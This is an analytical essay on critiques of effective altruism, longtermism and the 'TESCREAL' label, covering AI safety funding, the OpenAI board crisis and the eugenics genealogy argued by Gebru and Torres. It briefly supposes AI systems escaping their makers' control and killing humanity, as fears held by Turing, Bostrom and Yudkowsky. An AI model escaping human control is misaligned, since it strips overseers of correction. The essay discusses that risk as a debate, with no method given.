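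The computer scientist Timnit Gebru thinks this kind of money has distorted AI research. She lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Wired, 30 November 2022), she argues that billionaires who fear a machine apocalypse fund institutes, student groups and companies, and that "research priorities follow the funding". She points to a safety workshop at a leading AI conference that offered $100,000 in best-paper prizes and named the Future Fund as a sponsor. Meanwhile, she says, the companies that promise "beneficial" AI race to release models that spread disinformation and harm marginalised people.

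The fear of AI predates FTX. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the subject, in 2014, five years before FTX was founded. Many researchers outside effective altruism share this fear. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI scientists, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

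Gebru could accept all this and still object to the money's influence. Her claim about priorities is plausible for AI safety, a field so small in 2022 that a few million dollars could determine which questions people worked on. It is much less plausible for AI as a whole, which attracted about $90 billion of private investment that year. Two of her examples of harmful models came from Meta and Stability AI, which did not depend on effective altruists' money.

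Gebru's argument is better supported for OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, about 70% of the $704 million that Gebru says the company had raised. Both companies used their funds to build more powerful models, which Anthropic argues safety researchers need to study directly. Whether or not that is right, people who feared advanced AI helped pay for its development.

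### Who pays for AI safety now

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are still among the field's largest donors. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Early that year it set aside about $40 million for a single round of technical safety research, more than the Future Fund ever spent on AI grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, most of it for work on AI.

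Governments now pay for some AI safety work too. The British government's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. It also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

AI companies and their founders may soon outspend all of these. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI, but did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that will probably go to AI safety. Much of the money for AI safety research could soon depend on the share prices of the companies that build AI, so Gebru's worry about funders applies more directly to them than it did to Bankman-Fried, who made his money from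 cryptocurrency.

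## Do these beliefs form one Silicon Valley ideology?

Gebru's complaint about funding is part of a broader criticism that she developed with the philosopher Émile Torres. They think effective altruism and longtermism are the latest parts of a single ideology that drives Silicon Valley to build ever more powerful AI and excuses the harm companies do in the process. The criticism initially addressed only longtermism.

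### A creed that excuses harm

Torres used to be a longtermist and published a book defending the general idea, but had turned against it by 2021. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs that July, Torres argued that longtermism is a secular religion whose message rich people want to hear. According to Torres, it gives them a "moral excuse" by teaching that they needn't worry much about poverty, or about climate change short of a runaway disaster, and that they are better people for attending to humanity's cosmic future instead.

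The essay takes an example from Greaves and MacAskill. If 100 trillion people are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines the two philosophers in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the extinction risk by that tiny amount. Torres says that, by their own reasoning, they would have to toss a coin to choose between the buttons.

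Torres thinks that people matter equally whenever they live, and that we should make sacrifices for those whom climate change will hurt centuries from now. But Torres rejects the idea that bringing new people into existence is as morally important as saving people who already exist. In *Against longtermism*, an October 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres described where this idea could lead. On a cosmic view, a climate catastrophe that cut the population by three-quarters for two thousand years would matter about as much as a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two.

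Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who takes existential risk seriously, had already given the most disturbing example. In it, the head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Should the president destroy Germany? If a trillion people are yet to be born, the strike would save a million lives in expectation and kill about 80 million, so the answer is no. Bostrom's figure for future people is ten thousand times larger, which raises the expected number of lives saved to ten billion, and the answer then seems to be yes.

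A longtermist can reply that a nuclear attack in the middle of Europe might start a wider war. If that raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, the attack would be unjustified by the longtermist's own measure. This is a good reply, but it relies on a frightened president estimating tiny probabilities correctly. Some longtermists therefore add that some acts are forbidden even for the sake of the far future. Torres acknowledged this, but pointed out that Bostrom has argued for keeping preventive violence and global surveillance as options.

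Some of Torres's quotations are unfair. Both essays use Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", but his sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and he isn't one. He did call the collapse of civilisation a "small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence he suggested we might simply regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply on the effective altruists' online forum, complains that Torres confuses longtermism with one brand of technological utopianism, but concedes that some early longtermists put too much emphasis on that brand. The concession is fair, because Bostrom's largest numbers depend on space colonies and simulated minds, though Ord and MacAskill can argue for preventing extinction without mentioning either.

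### Why rich donors might like it

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, considers Bankman-Fried's alleged fraud a secondary issue. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) argues that the movement would be corrupt even if all its donors had obeyed the law, because it protects the economic order that made them rich.

Crary first objects to the method. Effective altruists and longtermists compare outcomes by adding up well-being from an abstract standpoint that belongs to nobody in particular. She thinks this standpoint hides injustices such as racism, because people can't understand what is wrong without knowing the history and the institutions that keep it going. She argues that those who rely on the method will therefore recommend remedies that leave these institutions alone. Her main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill discuss clean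 energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, but she thinks they never seriously consider changing how the economy works, so a billionaire who reads them can believe he is rescuing humanity without asking whether his own business is part of the problem.

Some effective altruists reply that they can assess social movements, not just malaria nets. Crary answers that their method prevents them from doing so. Her example does not support so strong a claim. It shows only that two authors neglected a kind of remedy. Her claim also seems to conflict with MacAskill's statement that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. She calls that statement empty rhetoric, because his practical advice is to give to effective charities.

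Donors plausibly prefer ideas that don't threaten them. But people worried about existential risk have also supported legislation that AI companies fought. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Crary could say that the bill would have regulated the companies without changing who owns them. Still, this support is evidence against the idea that longtermism's purpose is to keep technology companies comfortable.

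### The seven movements

The acronym TESCREAL became public only in 2023, so commentators who wrote in 2022, including Naughton, could have drawn on Torres's early essays but not on the larger theory. Torres explained the acronym in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. In April 2024, Gebru and Torres published their full paper in the online journal First Monday. In it, they examine what ideologies lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people.

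Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Transhumanists want to re-engineer people so that they live far longer and think far better. Extropianism was the original name of the organised transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect technology to change faster than people can understand, perhaps because AI improves itself, and modern cosmists expect people to merge with machines and spread through the universe. The remaining letters of the acronym stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

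The movements share people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' email list in the 1990s. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference on transhumanist themes. Jaan Tallinn, who lent cryptocurrency to Alameda, was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded two institutes that study existential risk.

They also share funding. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports the paper's claim that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, highlights one of these gifts in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle*, $665 million from a cryptocurrency tycoon to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI.

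Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to eugenics. The first eugenicists, followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Julian Huxley, an early champion of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the 1990s genetic engineering raised the possibility of improving people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres call a second wave of eugenics. They argue that the movements in the bundle inherited the early eugenicists' prejudices as well as their aim. Their evidence includes the movements' preoccupation with IQ and a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023.

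This shows that some leading figures held ugly views, but not that those views are part of the ideas. Most modern transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas the worst eugenic programmes sterilised people against their will. Critics can still reasonably worry that private choices would deepen inequality. Effective altruism also draws on Singer's argument about the drowning child, which did not come from Huxley.

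Torres also defines membership in two ways. Early in the article for Truthdig, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Later it is anyone "linked to more than one". The loose definition includes every longtermist who is also an effective altruist, and therefore almost everyone in the movement who works on existential risk, though few of them may want to become immortal or colonise galaxies. Torres uses the loose definition to show how many powerful people belong, but would need the strict one to claim that they share a utopian creed.

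The paper's conclusion about AGI doesn't depend on its history, so a reader could accept it and still think Gebru and Torres are wrong about eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test a system intended for every purpose this way, because there is no list of uses to test it against. They want researchers to build systems with well-defined tasks instead. They add that companies can present themselves as guardians against extinction while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the damage.

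### People who fear AI and people who want it faster

Ozy Brennan gives the best-known reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan objects that the label groups together people who oppose each other. For example, Yudkowsky, the most prominent of the "doomers", expects AI to kill everyone unless research stops. The investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people will die if it is delayed.

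Brennan accepts that the two men share some assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread to other stars. But Republicans and Democrats would also look alike to a medieval peasant, since they agree about elections and free speech. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the two parties share, but it doesn't help predict how they will vote on taxes. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the assumptions people share in a debate for agreement on the questions they are debating.

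Torres had anticipated part of this, writing in Truthdig that doomers and accelerationists argue from within the same worldview. DAIR quotes Torres's later judgement that accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". Yudkowsky has given Torres some good evidence. Asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Anyone who was sure that AGI would kill all eight billion people might risk a war that would kill fewer, even without considering the distant future. But Yudkowsky mentioned the stars, so the distant future does seem to affect how he weighs deaths today. Brennan accepts that rationalists and effective altruists act on some of philosophy's conclusions, and says only that Torres has found little evidence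 that they act on the most repugnant thought experiments.

We can still infer very little about policy from the vision. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, a position much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's. But Brennan goes too far in saying that the dispute between Torres and longtermists over AI and climate change is purely factual. Two people who agree that a risk of extinction is one in a thousand can disagree about how much to spend on reducing it if only one of them counts people who may never be born.

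James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend futurism from the left, compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory in an essay. They later returned to the acronym's faults in Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also discussed an alternative to "bourgeois futurism". "Conspiracy theory" is too harsh, because Gebru and Torres rely mostly on public links and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plot. But Hughes runs an institute sympathetic to transhumanism and opposes the billionaires' version of it, so people can believe in human enhancement without sharing the billionaires' politics.

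The TESCREAL label fits people on both sides of the board crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, so it would not have predicted which side they took. Torres lists Altman as a TESCREAList. Of the directors who dismissed him, Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and Tasha McCauley had served on a board of Effective Ventures. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. According to The New York Times, when executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Altman's supporters were trying to save the company.

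The vote against Altman was also not simply a battle between doomers and accelerationists. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, and that its members learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and another of the directors who voted against Altman, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Torres could correctly answer that everyone involved still wanted OpenAI to build AGI, but this doesn't show that they shared an ideology, because investors who only hoped to make money from AGI wanted the same thing.

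### What an idea's origins can show

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, it doesn't follow that warnings about AI are false. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which medical researchers still use. Whether an advanced AI system would escape its makers' control depends on how such systems work, not on anything about Huxley or the Extropians.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the effective altruists' forum, applies Gebru and Torres's method to their own work, claiming that their talk of techno-religious prophecy echoes theological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century. That may be true, but it no more refutes Gebru and Torres than their genealogy refutes Yudkowsky.

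An idea's history can still matter, partly because it can reveal a value judgement inside a definition. When Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, he was concerned with threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman, and he included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than cleverer ones. Most people who use the term today mean something like extinction, but it's worth checking which meaning is intended, because a future in which people stay as they are could count as a catastrophe under the older one.

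History also affects how much weight to give agreement among experts. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI is only a judgement, so it would be more reassuring if many people had reached similar figures independently. If they all learned to think about the question from the same few websites, their agreement is weaker evidence. That would be a reason to be less confident in the estimate, but not to replace it with zero.

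In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk she gave in April, Crary (2026) extends the history to effective altruism itself. She says that longtermism came first. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, and Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. She is right that the central longtermist argument is older than the movement, since Bostrom made the case for putting the reduction of existential risk first in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. But although Ord knew Bostrom, his first organisation, Giving What We Can, began by raising money for poor people, not as an AI project.

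### Motive or cover

Gebru and Torres think the ideologies drive the AI race, but Crary's talk treats longtermism mainly as a way for AI companies to launder their reputations, by presenting AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project. She quotes Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." Without these beliefs, companies would lose interest in AGI if the beliefs are their motive, but would find another excuse if the beliefs are only cover.

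Beliefs probably mattered more at the start. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when it had no obvious way to make money, and met Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit. But the ambition was decades older than the Extropians. The researchers who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s already hoped to make machines simulate every aspect of intelligence. Today the potential profits are large enough to explain most of the spending. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, still traces the AGI race to the movement. But Crary observes that AI leaders have moved from warning of doom towards favouring acceleration during Donald Trump's second term. If they gave up their fears as soon as the politics changed, those fears probably never drove them.

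Crary's claim that longtermists defend the race is less convincing, because many of them want to slow it down. She also doubts that large language models will become "agentic", meaning able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, which she thinks they would need to set off an explosion of self-improvement. But a system could improve AI by being good at research, whether or not it reflects on its impulses. The evaluator METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete has grown rapidly.

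She makes a stronger case when she complains that "AI safety" often leaves out privacy, biased algorithms and the treatment of workers. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues that talk of AGI makes its arrival seem inevitable and gives government officials an excuse to do nothing about the systems that already affect people. Officials could use that excuse whether or not anyone in Silicon Valley believes in a posthuman future.
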